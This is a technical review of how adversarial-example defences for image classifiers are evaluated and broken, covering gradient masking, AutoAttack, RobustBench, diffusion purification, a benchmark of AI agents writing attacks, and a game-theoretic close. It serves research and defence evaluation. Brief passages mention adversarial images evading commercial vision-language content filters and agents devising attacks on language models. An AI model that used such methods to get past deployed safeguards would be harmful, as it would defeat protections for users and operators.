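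The blocked step can also be inside the network. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It was designed to invalidate the gradient. The loss consists of tiny plateaus with jumps between them, so the gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, which gives the slope on a scale larger than the plateaus. This reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

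The designers tested k-Winners-Take-All with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagree because, in their experience, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

### Randomness inside the defence

Some defences draw random numbers each time they classify an image. They may resize it by a random amount or switch off random units in the network. An attacker who computes the gradient for one draw is then optimizing against a classifier that will have changed by the next query. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

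$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

For example, suppose the true average slope for some pixel is 1, and each draw adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has the correct sign 84% of the time, and the average of 400 draws has it 98% of the time.

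Xie and colleagues defended ImageNet classifiers by randomly resizing and padding the images. Their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, left 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step of the attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

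A search can miss attacks on a randomized defence if it averages only after the attacks are finished. Mixup Inference is a defence that blends each input with randomly chosen other images and averages the resulting scores. Its original evaluation ran several separate PGD attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that averaging perturbations from failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good perturbation. They attacked the complete mixing procedure, averaging at every step, and measured 43.9% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

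Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. One defence in the 2020 re-evaluation misclassified unmodified test images 5% to 10% of the time, by chance. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same image 14 times has a better than even chance of seeing an error. The worst-case loss of a randomised classifier averages over its random draws as well as over the images, so a single error doesn't establish that an attack works. The evaluator has to run the finished adversarial example again with fresh randomness.

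### A score gap of 200

Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}\{i = y\}.$$

The derivative of the loss is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the correct label's score and $p_j$ with respect to a wrong label's. If the correct label scores 0 and every other label scores $-200$, a wrong label's probability is about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores that probability as 0 and the correct label's as 1. Every derivative is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the pixels. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, which is zero here, so no pixel moves.

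In exact arithmetic the gradient would be tiny, but PGD would still work because it uses only the gradient's sign. Rounding makes it fail, and the problem starts well before the gap reaches 200. The derivative for the correct label rounds to zero at a gap of about 17, and the derivatives for the wrong labels round to zero at about 104.

A large score gap need not mean that adversarial examples are far away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If the gap depends linearly on them with weights of average size 2.1, changing each value by 8/255 in the right direction changes the gap by

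$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 3{,}072 \times 2.1 \approx 202,$$

enough to change the label. An attack on the cross-entropy loss would not find this change. An attack on the margin would find it in one step, since the margin is just the difference of two scores and its slope is the same at a gap of 200 as at a gap of 2.

Tramèr and colleagues found such scores in a defence by Pang and colleagues, which assigns each label a fixed target vector and picks the label whose target is closest to the network's output. The best score was typically near 0 and the others near $-200$. Dividing all the scores by a large constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. This drop was suspicious because dividing the scores cannot change any label. When they replaced cross-entropy and instead minimized the distance between the network's output and the target of each wrong label in turn, accuracy fell below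 0.5%.

Another defence, which trained several networks to output the digits of an error-correcting code, passed its scores through a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. Verma and Swami, who designed it, reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon = 0.5$. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives the grey image one label, so with ten equally common labels it can be right for at most 10% of the images. Verma and Swami had taken the decline in accuracy at large $\epsilon$ as evidence against gradient masking, but at 0.5 accuracy should have fallen to 10% or less. At $\epsilon = 0.031$, where the original accuracy was 57%, Tramèr and colleagues got it below 20% by removing the unstable operations and using a margin-based loss. They got it below 5% by also targeting each wrong label separately,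 with five random starts for each.

### Too few steps and too few restarts

Sometimes the loss is fine and the evaluator just gives up too soon. Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Its authors had used ten steps of length $\epsilon/10$. Ten such steps cover a distance of $\epsilon$ in total, but a pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range has to travel $2\epsilon$ to reach the other. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same attack and changed its settings one after another:

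| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it had converged, but 10% was still far from the final figure. PGD had stopped at local peaks of the loss, a problem that restarts can help with. If one run finds an existing adversarial example with probability 0.3, five independent runs all miss it with probability $0.7^5$, or 17%. Restarts are nearly useless when the gradient is zero, because each run ends where it began.

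The evaluator should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another on images 41 to 100. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but together they leave 0%, because at least one of them succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the combined accuracy.

Established attacks can miss adversarial examples even with sensible settings. Bastani and colleagues searched only the linear region around each input. Croce and colleagues searched 400 or 500 linear regions, choosing each new one near the best example found so far, with an attack that needs no step size. They found that PGD and two other established attacks overestimated $\ell_2$ robustness, sometimes by a large margin, for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and for some provably robust networks.

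### When the loss rewards the wrong outcome

An attack can maximize its loss perfectly and still fail if a high loss does not mean that the defended system makes an error. This often happens with defences that reject suspicious inputs, because the attacker must both produce a wrong label and avoid the detector.

One such detector adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the scores shift in an unusual way. The paper that proposed it reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks are detectable for opposite reasons. PGD pushes the wrong label to an abnormally high score, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop at the boundary, where a little noise flips the label back. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's scores. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and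 a version that used ten sources of noise and more computation caught 10%. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time. The original paper's attack had also averaged over the noise, but it used the standard PGD objective and rarely succeeded.

A recent case has a similar flaw in the objective and no rejection step. Wang and colleagues proposed a defence called DUCAT in 2024. For a problem with $K$ labels, the network has $2K$ scores, so that each real label $y$ has its own dummy label $y+K$. Training steers attacked images of a cat towards "dummy cat". At the end, the system translates "dummy cat" back into "cat". Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why standard attacks do badly here. They try to make the first of these quantities negative, when an actual error requires the second to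 be negative:

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the score of label $i$. Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dummy cat" 4 and "dog", the best of the rest, 1. An attack lowers "cat" to 2 and raises "dummy cat" to 6. The standard margin drops from 1 to $-4$, apparently a clear success. But the final label is still "cat", and the margin that matters has grown from 4 to 5. The attack has made the classifier safer.

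DAWA lowers both scores at once, giving more weight to whichever is currently higher. It also divides the scores by the gap between the top two, which prevents the rounding problem described above. Yu and colleagues compared DAWA with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that uses 4,900 steps, on networks that combine DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training. The limit was 8/255 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels.

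| Training combined with DUCAT | Dataset | No attack | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| PGD | CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

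For the network in the first row, 100 steps of DAWA were enough to reach 32.01%. (A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% for AutoAttack and 26.42% for the longer DAWA run on that network, so the exact numbers are a little uncertain, but the drop is about the same size.)

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that had no proof of robustness but were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks circumvented six of those seven completely and one partially. In their conclusion, Athalye and colleagues say that seven of the nine were circumvented, without mentioning that one was only partial. PixelDefend, one of the six counted as completely circumvented, still had 9% accuracy under attack.

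Attacks only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit image with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Differentiating through the search for that image does not give a usable gradient. The attackers avoided this problem by reparameterization, searching over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels, so they needed to differentiate through the generator only once. This produced adversarial examples that the generator could produce, which a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. The real replacement step was imperfect and changed them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy. Some of the remaining robustness therefore depends on errors in the replacement step.

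Two defences held up under the new attacks. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy, in line with the original claim. The other defence was cascade adversarial training, for which Na and colleagues had claimed only 16% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.015$, where the network of Mądry and colleagues has over 70%. Na and colleagues had already tested their defence with a strong attack, so the new attacks could lower the claimed accuracy only a little.

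Guo and colleagues, whose defence rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones, replied that it might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the patching works. That is a fair point, but it concerns a different threat model. Ma and colleagues replied that they had never meant their method, a statistic for recognising adversarial examples, as a defence. However, their paper had reported an adaptive attack against it with a success rate of 0%.

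By 2020 nearly every new defence came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from the major machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and circumvented all thirteen. They counted a defence as circumvented if its accuracy fell well below the original claim, so the count includes Mixup Inference, which ended at 43.9%, as well as Ensemble Diversity, which ended at 0%. They wrote to all the authors before submitting the paper, and every group but one, which did not answer, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

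Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they attacked, but the thirteen were not a random sample and did not include adversarial training on its own. The attacks needed no new techniques, so the original evaluators could have used the same tools. But no single attack would have worked on every defence, which is why Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate adaptive attacks. Undefended systems remain easy to attack. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on publicly available models and transferred the images to commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. In hundreds of attempts to disguise identities or evade content filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

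The 2018 paper also lists symptoms of gradient masking. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model may beat attacks with full access, and random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. In each of these cases, a weaker or more restricted search does better than it should, so the main search must be missing attacks. A search is also missing attacks if it sometimes fails with no limit on the changes. The absence of these symptoms does not show that the main search finds every attack, because the other searches may miss the same ones.

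### Diffusion-based purification

A purifier tries to remove the adversarial change from an image before classification. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early examples. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture in many small steps. DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds some noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. This combines several of the difficulties above. The defence is random, and it runs a large network dozens of times in a row. Computing an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every run, which usually don't fit in a graphics card's memory.

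The DiffPure evaluation therefore used an approximate gradient, computed with the adjoint method. It also checked for gradient masking with Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Square Attack succeeded less often than AutoAttack, and the DiffPure paper concluded that the results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking", but both searches may have been weak.

Later work showed that early tests of diffusion-based purifiers had missed attacks, though it took several attempts to develop a proper test. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that most evaluations of purifiers still treated BPDA as the strongest attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed AutoAttack's failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness, and proposed an attack with an additional loss on the intermediate images. *ADBM* (2024) then criticised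 the improved tests. One used an approximate gradient, and another computed the full gradient but took too few steps or averaged over too few random draws.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) solve the memory problem by recomputing. During purification, they save only the image and the noise at each step. To get the gradient, they go backwards through the steps, reloading one saved image at a time, repeating that step and multiplying its derivative into the result. The gradient is exact, and the memory needed to compute it doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the attack takes longer. They average each gradient over 20 random purifications. After the attack, they classify each adversarial image again using 50 purifications to reduce the effect of chance.

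On CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255, the original DiffPure evaluation had reported 70.64% robust accuracy. Du and colleagues measured 42.75%, with 93.33% accuracy on unmodified images. They measured 35.29% robust accuracy for a second diffusion purifier, which works in discrete steps, and 6.08% for a purifier built on an energy-based model, another kind of generator. The DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88% for the DiffPure type of model, close to their 42.75%. But when Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack and checked each of its images with 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn that stopping at the first random failure can overstate an attack's success, which may account for part of the difference.

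The amount of computation attacks need remains an obstacle. *Keep It Real* (2025) first tried an attack that approximated the gradient with a separate network, but accuracy was 69%, higher than without any attack. A second attack, against a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps, took two days on two A100 graphics cards. Of 64 images initially classified correctly, 14.1% were still classified correctly after that attack.

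Some newer purifiers clean an image by running their own optimization, computing a gradient at each step and moving the image along it. The attacker has to differentiate through these steps, which requires second derivatives. *TARO* (2026) warns that software can easily treat the purifier's gradient as a constant and drop the second-derivative terms without an error message. The evaluator then believes the attack had full access to the defence, when it actually followed an incomplete gradient.

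## How far do standard attack suites narrow the gap?

An evaluator who runs several different attacks depends less on any one of them working. AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, so it doesn't need tuning for each classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on 49 published classifiers that don't use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of them, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. They proposed it as the minimal test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. On some defences, no later attack has lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point, but on others the figure was tens of points too high.

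### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, long enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It then checks its progress at preset steps, which are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 for a budget of 100. The attack halves its step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The long early steps explore the allowed set, and the short later ones approach a local maximum of the loss. Adjusting the step size this way guards against bad choices like those that made Ensemble Diversity look robust.

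One version of Auto-PGD maximizes cross-entropy, which gives a zero gradient when the gaps between scores are large. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{-m(x,y)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}.$$

Here $m(x,y)$ is the margin, and $f_{(1)}(x)$ and $f_{(3)}(x)$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only when the classifier mislabels $x$. If the correct label scores 0 and the next two highest scores are $-200$ and $-210$, the loss is $-200/210$, or about $-0.95$. Dividing all the scores by 100 changes neither the loss nor its gradient with respect to the pixels, so large gaps between scores do not alone make the gradient vanish.

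The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 classifiers trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The strongest version of PGD with a fixed step size reduced it to 54.84% and 50.47%, respectively.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims for one wrong label at a time. It tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The targeted form reduced accuracy more than the untargeted form with five restarts on 35 of 36 classifiers of photographs, by as much as 12.48 points.

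FAB, a boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the label. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat. It succeeds if the change it finds is within the limit $\epsilon$. FAB follows the gradients of the classifier's scores, so it does not depend on a well-chosen loss. Croce and Hein found that it often works on classifiers with masked gradients. It is unsuitable for randomised classifiers because it stops so close to the boundary that a small variation in the classifier can restore the correct label.

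Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, queries the classifier up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It can therefore find adversarial examples even if gradient masking makes the other three attacks fail together.

The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on five of the classifiers, named after their designers.

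| Classifier | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
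| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |

Any of the four attacks can fail badly on its own. Across all the classifiers, the cross-entropy attack fell as much as 89 points behind the best single attack, Square Attack as much as 70 points and FAB as much as 59. The DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind.

### Combining the attacks image by image

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 unmodified images correctly. Attack A finds adversarial examples for 30 of the 80, and attack B finds them for 28, including 20 that attack A also breaks. Together they break $30 + 28 - 20 = 38$ images, so robust accuracy is at most 42%. Attack A alone would give an upper bound of 50%, and attack B alone 52%.

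The 42% figure is a sound bound because "run both attacks and submit whichever result works" is itself an attacker strategy. Readers cannot calculate it if an evaluator publishes only the two separate accuracies. The attacks would break 30 images between them if the lists of images they break overlapped as much as possible, and 58 if the lists did not overlap, so the combined bound could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. Averaging the two accuracies gives 51%, a looser bound than attack A gives alone.

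AutoAttack can combine its results this way with little extra computation by running its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. On Wang and Zhang's network, accuracy was 29.10% under the strongest single attack and 26.93% under the combination, so the other three attacks broke another 217 of the 10,000 test images.

### RobustBench's rules and scores

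*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds undefended networks for comparison, calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench limits $\ell_\infty$ perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Entrants must describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network, and the organisers then run the attacks themselves. If an outside attack lowers an entry's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists the lower figure in a separate column.

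The organisers accept only classifiers that meet three technical conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is in general not zero.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- The classifier does not run an optimization loop while classifying.

These conditions exclude defences such as thermometer encoding, random resizing, Defense-GAN and DiffPure. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder, and that no standard evaluation works reliably on them. They admit that the restriction may bias the leaderboard, but prefer reliable figures to accepting every defence. A defence missing from RobustBench may still be robust, but running AutoAttack on it independently doesn't give a figure as reliable as those on the leaderboard.

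In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard classified 92.23% of unmodified images correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack. ImageNet was harder, and one classifier that Croce and Hein tested on 1,000 ImageNet images in 2020 classified only 27.6% correctly under attack at the leaderboard's perturbation limit, compared with the 33.38% its designers had reported.

Those scores are now out of date, as adversarial training has since grown much larger. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reports that designers have trained CIFAR-10 networks on up to 300 million different images. *VanillaBench* finds that the newest robust models come closer than early ones to the ordinary accuracy of undefended networks, though the difference is still substantial.

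### How much stronger attacks lower the figures

For classifiers trained on attacked images, stronger attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figure very little. In tests by the designers of the top three CIFAR-10 entries of 2021, MultiTargeted, which tries the wrong labels one by one, lowered the scores from 66.58% to 66.56%, from 65.88% to 65.87% and from 64.64% to 64.58%. In the 2020 test, AutoAttack failed to lower the originally reported accuracy of only one classifier, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% under PGD with 180 restarts. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best attack on the leaderboard in 2021 was 0.03 points ahead of the second and 0.07 ahead of the third.

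Even a reduced version of the suite comes fairly close. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time, and it reports accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. It justifies omitting FAB by saying that the attack posed no threat to the models it evaluated. That may be true, but leaving it out would be risky for an unfamiliar defence, because FAB was the strongest single attack on Wang and Zhang's network. New attacks continue to appear, and *SDM* (2026) claims state-of-the-art success rates with about as much computation as earlier methods.

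Agreement between attacks suggests that more attacks of the same kind would barely lower the measured accuracy, but only a certificate can show how far that accuracy may be from the true robust accuracy. For one MNIST classifier trained to be provably robust, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and a verifier had proved at least 93.32%. The classifier's robustness is therefore unresolved on at most 64 of the 10,000 test images. RobustBench does not collect certificates, on the grounds that they often underestimate robustness significantly, so it ranks classifiers by upper bounds on robust accuracy.

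The suite can also greatly overestimate the robust accuracy of a classifier that meets all three conditions. Xiao and colleagues' network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues reduced this to 7.40% by giving Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one. They had doubted the first result because Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points at that stage.

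Such a warning depends on at least one of the four attacks working. DUCAT, the defence with dummy labels, also appears to meet the three conditions, yet AutoAttack's figure for one DUCAT network was at least 29 points too high. If all four attacks optimize the same wrong objective, they can all fail, and the warning may not appear.

### Diagnostic checks and the oscillatory defence

Evaluators use further checks to find out whether a search is missing attacks. Four are common.

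| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run more steps | Accuracy falls and then levels off | The search stopped too early |
| Allow larger changes | Accuracy never rises, and eventually drops to chance level or below | The search fails at the larger limit and perhaps at the smaller one too |
| Transfer adversarial examples from another network | Accuracy stays above that under direct attack | The direct attack misses adversarial examples |
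| Run an attack that needs no gradients | Accuracy stays above that under gradient-based attack | The classifier may be masking its gradients |

Passing these checks is necessary because each violation exposes a bound that is too high, or at least a search that isn't working as it should. Passing is not sufficient, however. Let $r$ be the true robust accuracy, and let $w$, $t$ and $g$ be the accuracies under a direct gradient-based attack, a transfer attack and a gradient-free attack on the same test images. Each of the three is an upper bound, so

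$$r \le \min(w, t, g).$$

If $t$ is below $w$, then $w$ is not tight. If $w$ is the smallest, the checks pass, but $r$ can still be anything from 0 to $w$. A curve that levels off doesn't prove that $w$ is tight either, as PGD's results on Ensemble Diversity showed. DiffPure passed the gradient-free check, but Du and colleagues later lowered its accuracy by almost 28 points.

Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), a 2026 defence by Habibi and colleagues, passes some of these checks and fails another. It uses a network whose units are small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours towards alignment over a few time steps. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. OPL does not train on attacked images or use purification. The vectors start in random positions, so the classifier is randomised, and Habibi and colleagues tested it with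 a version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 draws.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the OPL defence had 86.81% accuracy on unmodified images and 76.63% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under PGD was 79.80% after 10 steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100, so it had almost stopped falling. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left accuracy higher, at 81.81%, as expected. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, without using the defended model, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, about 6 points lower than AutoAttack did with full access to the model.

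Habibi and colleagues do not treat the AutoAttack score as a worst-case figure and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. Their own results already support a bound of 70.59%, and combining the attacks image by image might lower it again. If the PGD and transfer figures come from the same network and test images, PGD broke 10.71% of the images and the transfer attack broke 16.22%, so together they left between 59.88% and 70.59% correctly classified, depending on how many images both attacks broke.

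The transfer results also make it less clear what the pretraining does. Without it, the oscillating network had 64.98% accuracy under AutoAttack and, as expected, a higher 67.05% under transfer. Pretraining raised the first figure by 11.65 points but the second by only 3.54. It may have made the network more robust, but part of the larger gain could come from AutoAttack working less well. When Habibi and colleagues used four-dimensional vectors instead of two-dimensional ones, accuracy on unmodified images rose to 92.06%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.03%. They suspect that two-dimensional vectors constrain each other too tightly for an attacker to exploit. The scores are also consistent with the two-dimensional network just being harder to attack with gradients.

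The paper claims a lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure, whose AutoAttack score it lists as 71.29%. But both scores are upper bounds, and later attacks have greatly lowered DiffPure's. Comparing two upper bounds can't establish which classifier is more robust.

### Attacks written by AI agents

When the standard suite handles a defence badly, someone usually has to write a new attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes writing and running code specific to the defence as the best way for a person to mount a strong adaptive attack on most image defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write such attacks. They collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers and added 24 from a self-study course, for which known defences had been rewritten to make them easy to analyse.

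The agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the limit. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Anyone can check this by running the defence.

Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four stages: getting the defence to run on an image, making the defence differentiable, trying a single FGSM step and running an iterative attack. In March 2025 the best model on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

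Some of the agents' mistakes resemble those of human evaluators. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, so that an FGSM attack ran but the iterative attack made no progress, the agent never found the right remedy. Other failures were unrelated to robustness. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version does not have.

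The version published at ICML 2025, also called *AutoAdvExBench*, reports higher success rates with a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and with several agents combined:

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The March version gives both 6 and 9 successes out of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model's success rate on real code is somewhat uncertain. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes the gap between simplified and real code as four- to sixfold, which fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the ratio is about 2.5 for the other three rows. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may well do better. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since running the models in the March version took between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

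The 37% is not the share of the defences that are breakable. The collection includes some adversarially trained networks, and the better networks of this kind keep more than half of their accuracy under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack's figures for these networks are nearly right, no attacker could score a success against them. A success also doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because Carlini and colleagues may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which could have been in the models' training data. Giving a model the attack paper did not help much in the March tests, but it might help a stronger model more. *Auto-ART* therefore proposes a benchmark of code written after the models' training data ends.

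Agents can improve attack algorithms as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

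## What does game theory say about omitted attacker strategies?

An attack search that leaves out strategies can understate how often a fixed classifier goes wrong. This underestimate can grow when a defender uses the same search to choose which classifier to deploy, because the choice will favour classifiers that happen to do well against the attacks in the search. Game theory models the defender's choice of classifier and the attacker's choice of attack together, in a game where the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

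### The game and its value

Let $F$ be the set of classifiers available to the defender and $A$ the set of attacker strategies. If the defender plays $f$ and the attacker plays $a$, the defender loses the expected error $L(f,a)$ and the attacker gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. Either player may use a mixed strategy, which picks among strategies at random with fixed probabilities. For the defender, a mixed strategy is a randomised ensemble, which draws one of several classifiers for each query. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

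The value of the game is the lowest expected loss that the defender can guarantee:

$$V(F,A) = \min_{p} \; \max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{f \in F} p_f \, L(f,a),$$

where $p_f$ is the probability of drawing $f$. (For infinite sets, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.) If both sets are finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the attacker can guarantee the same amount with a mixed strategy $q$, even if he has to commit to it first. A pair $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

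Take two classifiers and three attacks. The last two rows give the expected losses of two mixtures.

| Defender plays | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Each with probability 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Classifier 1 with probability 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Suppose the defender knows only a1 and a2. If she plays classifier 1 with probability $p$, her expected loss is $0.6 - 0.4p$ against a1 and $0.2 + 0.4p$ against a2. These are equal at $p = 0.5$, so she plays each classifier with equal probability and expects to lose 0.40. But her expected loss against a3 is $0.3 + 0.6p$, which is 0.60 at $p = 0.5$. Always using classifier 2 would give her the same worst-case loss without randomising.

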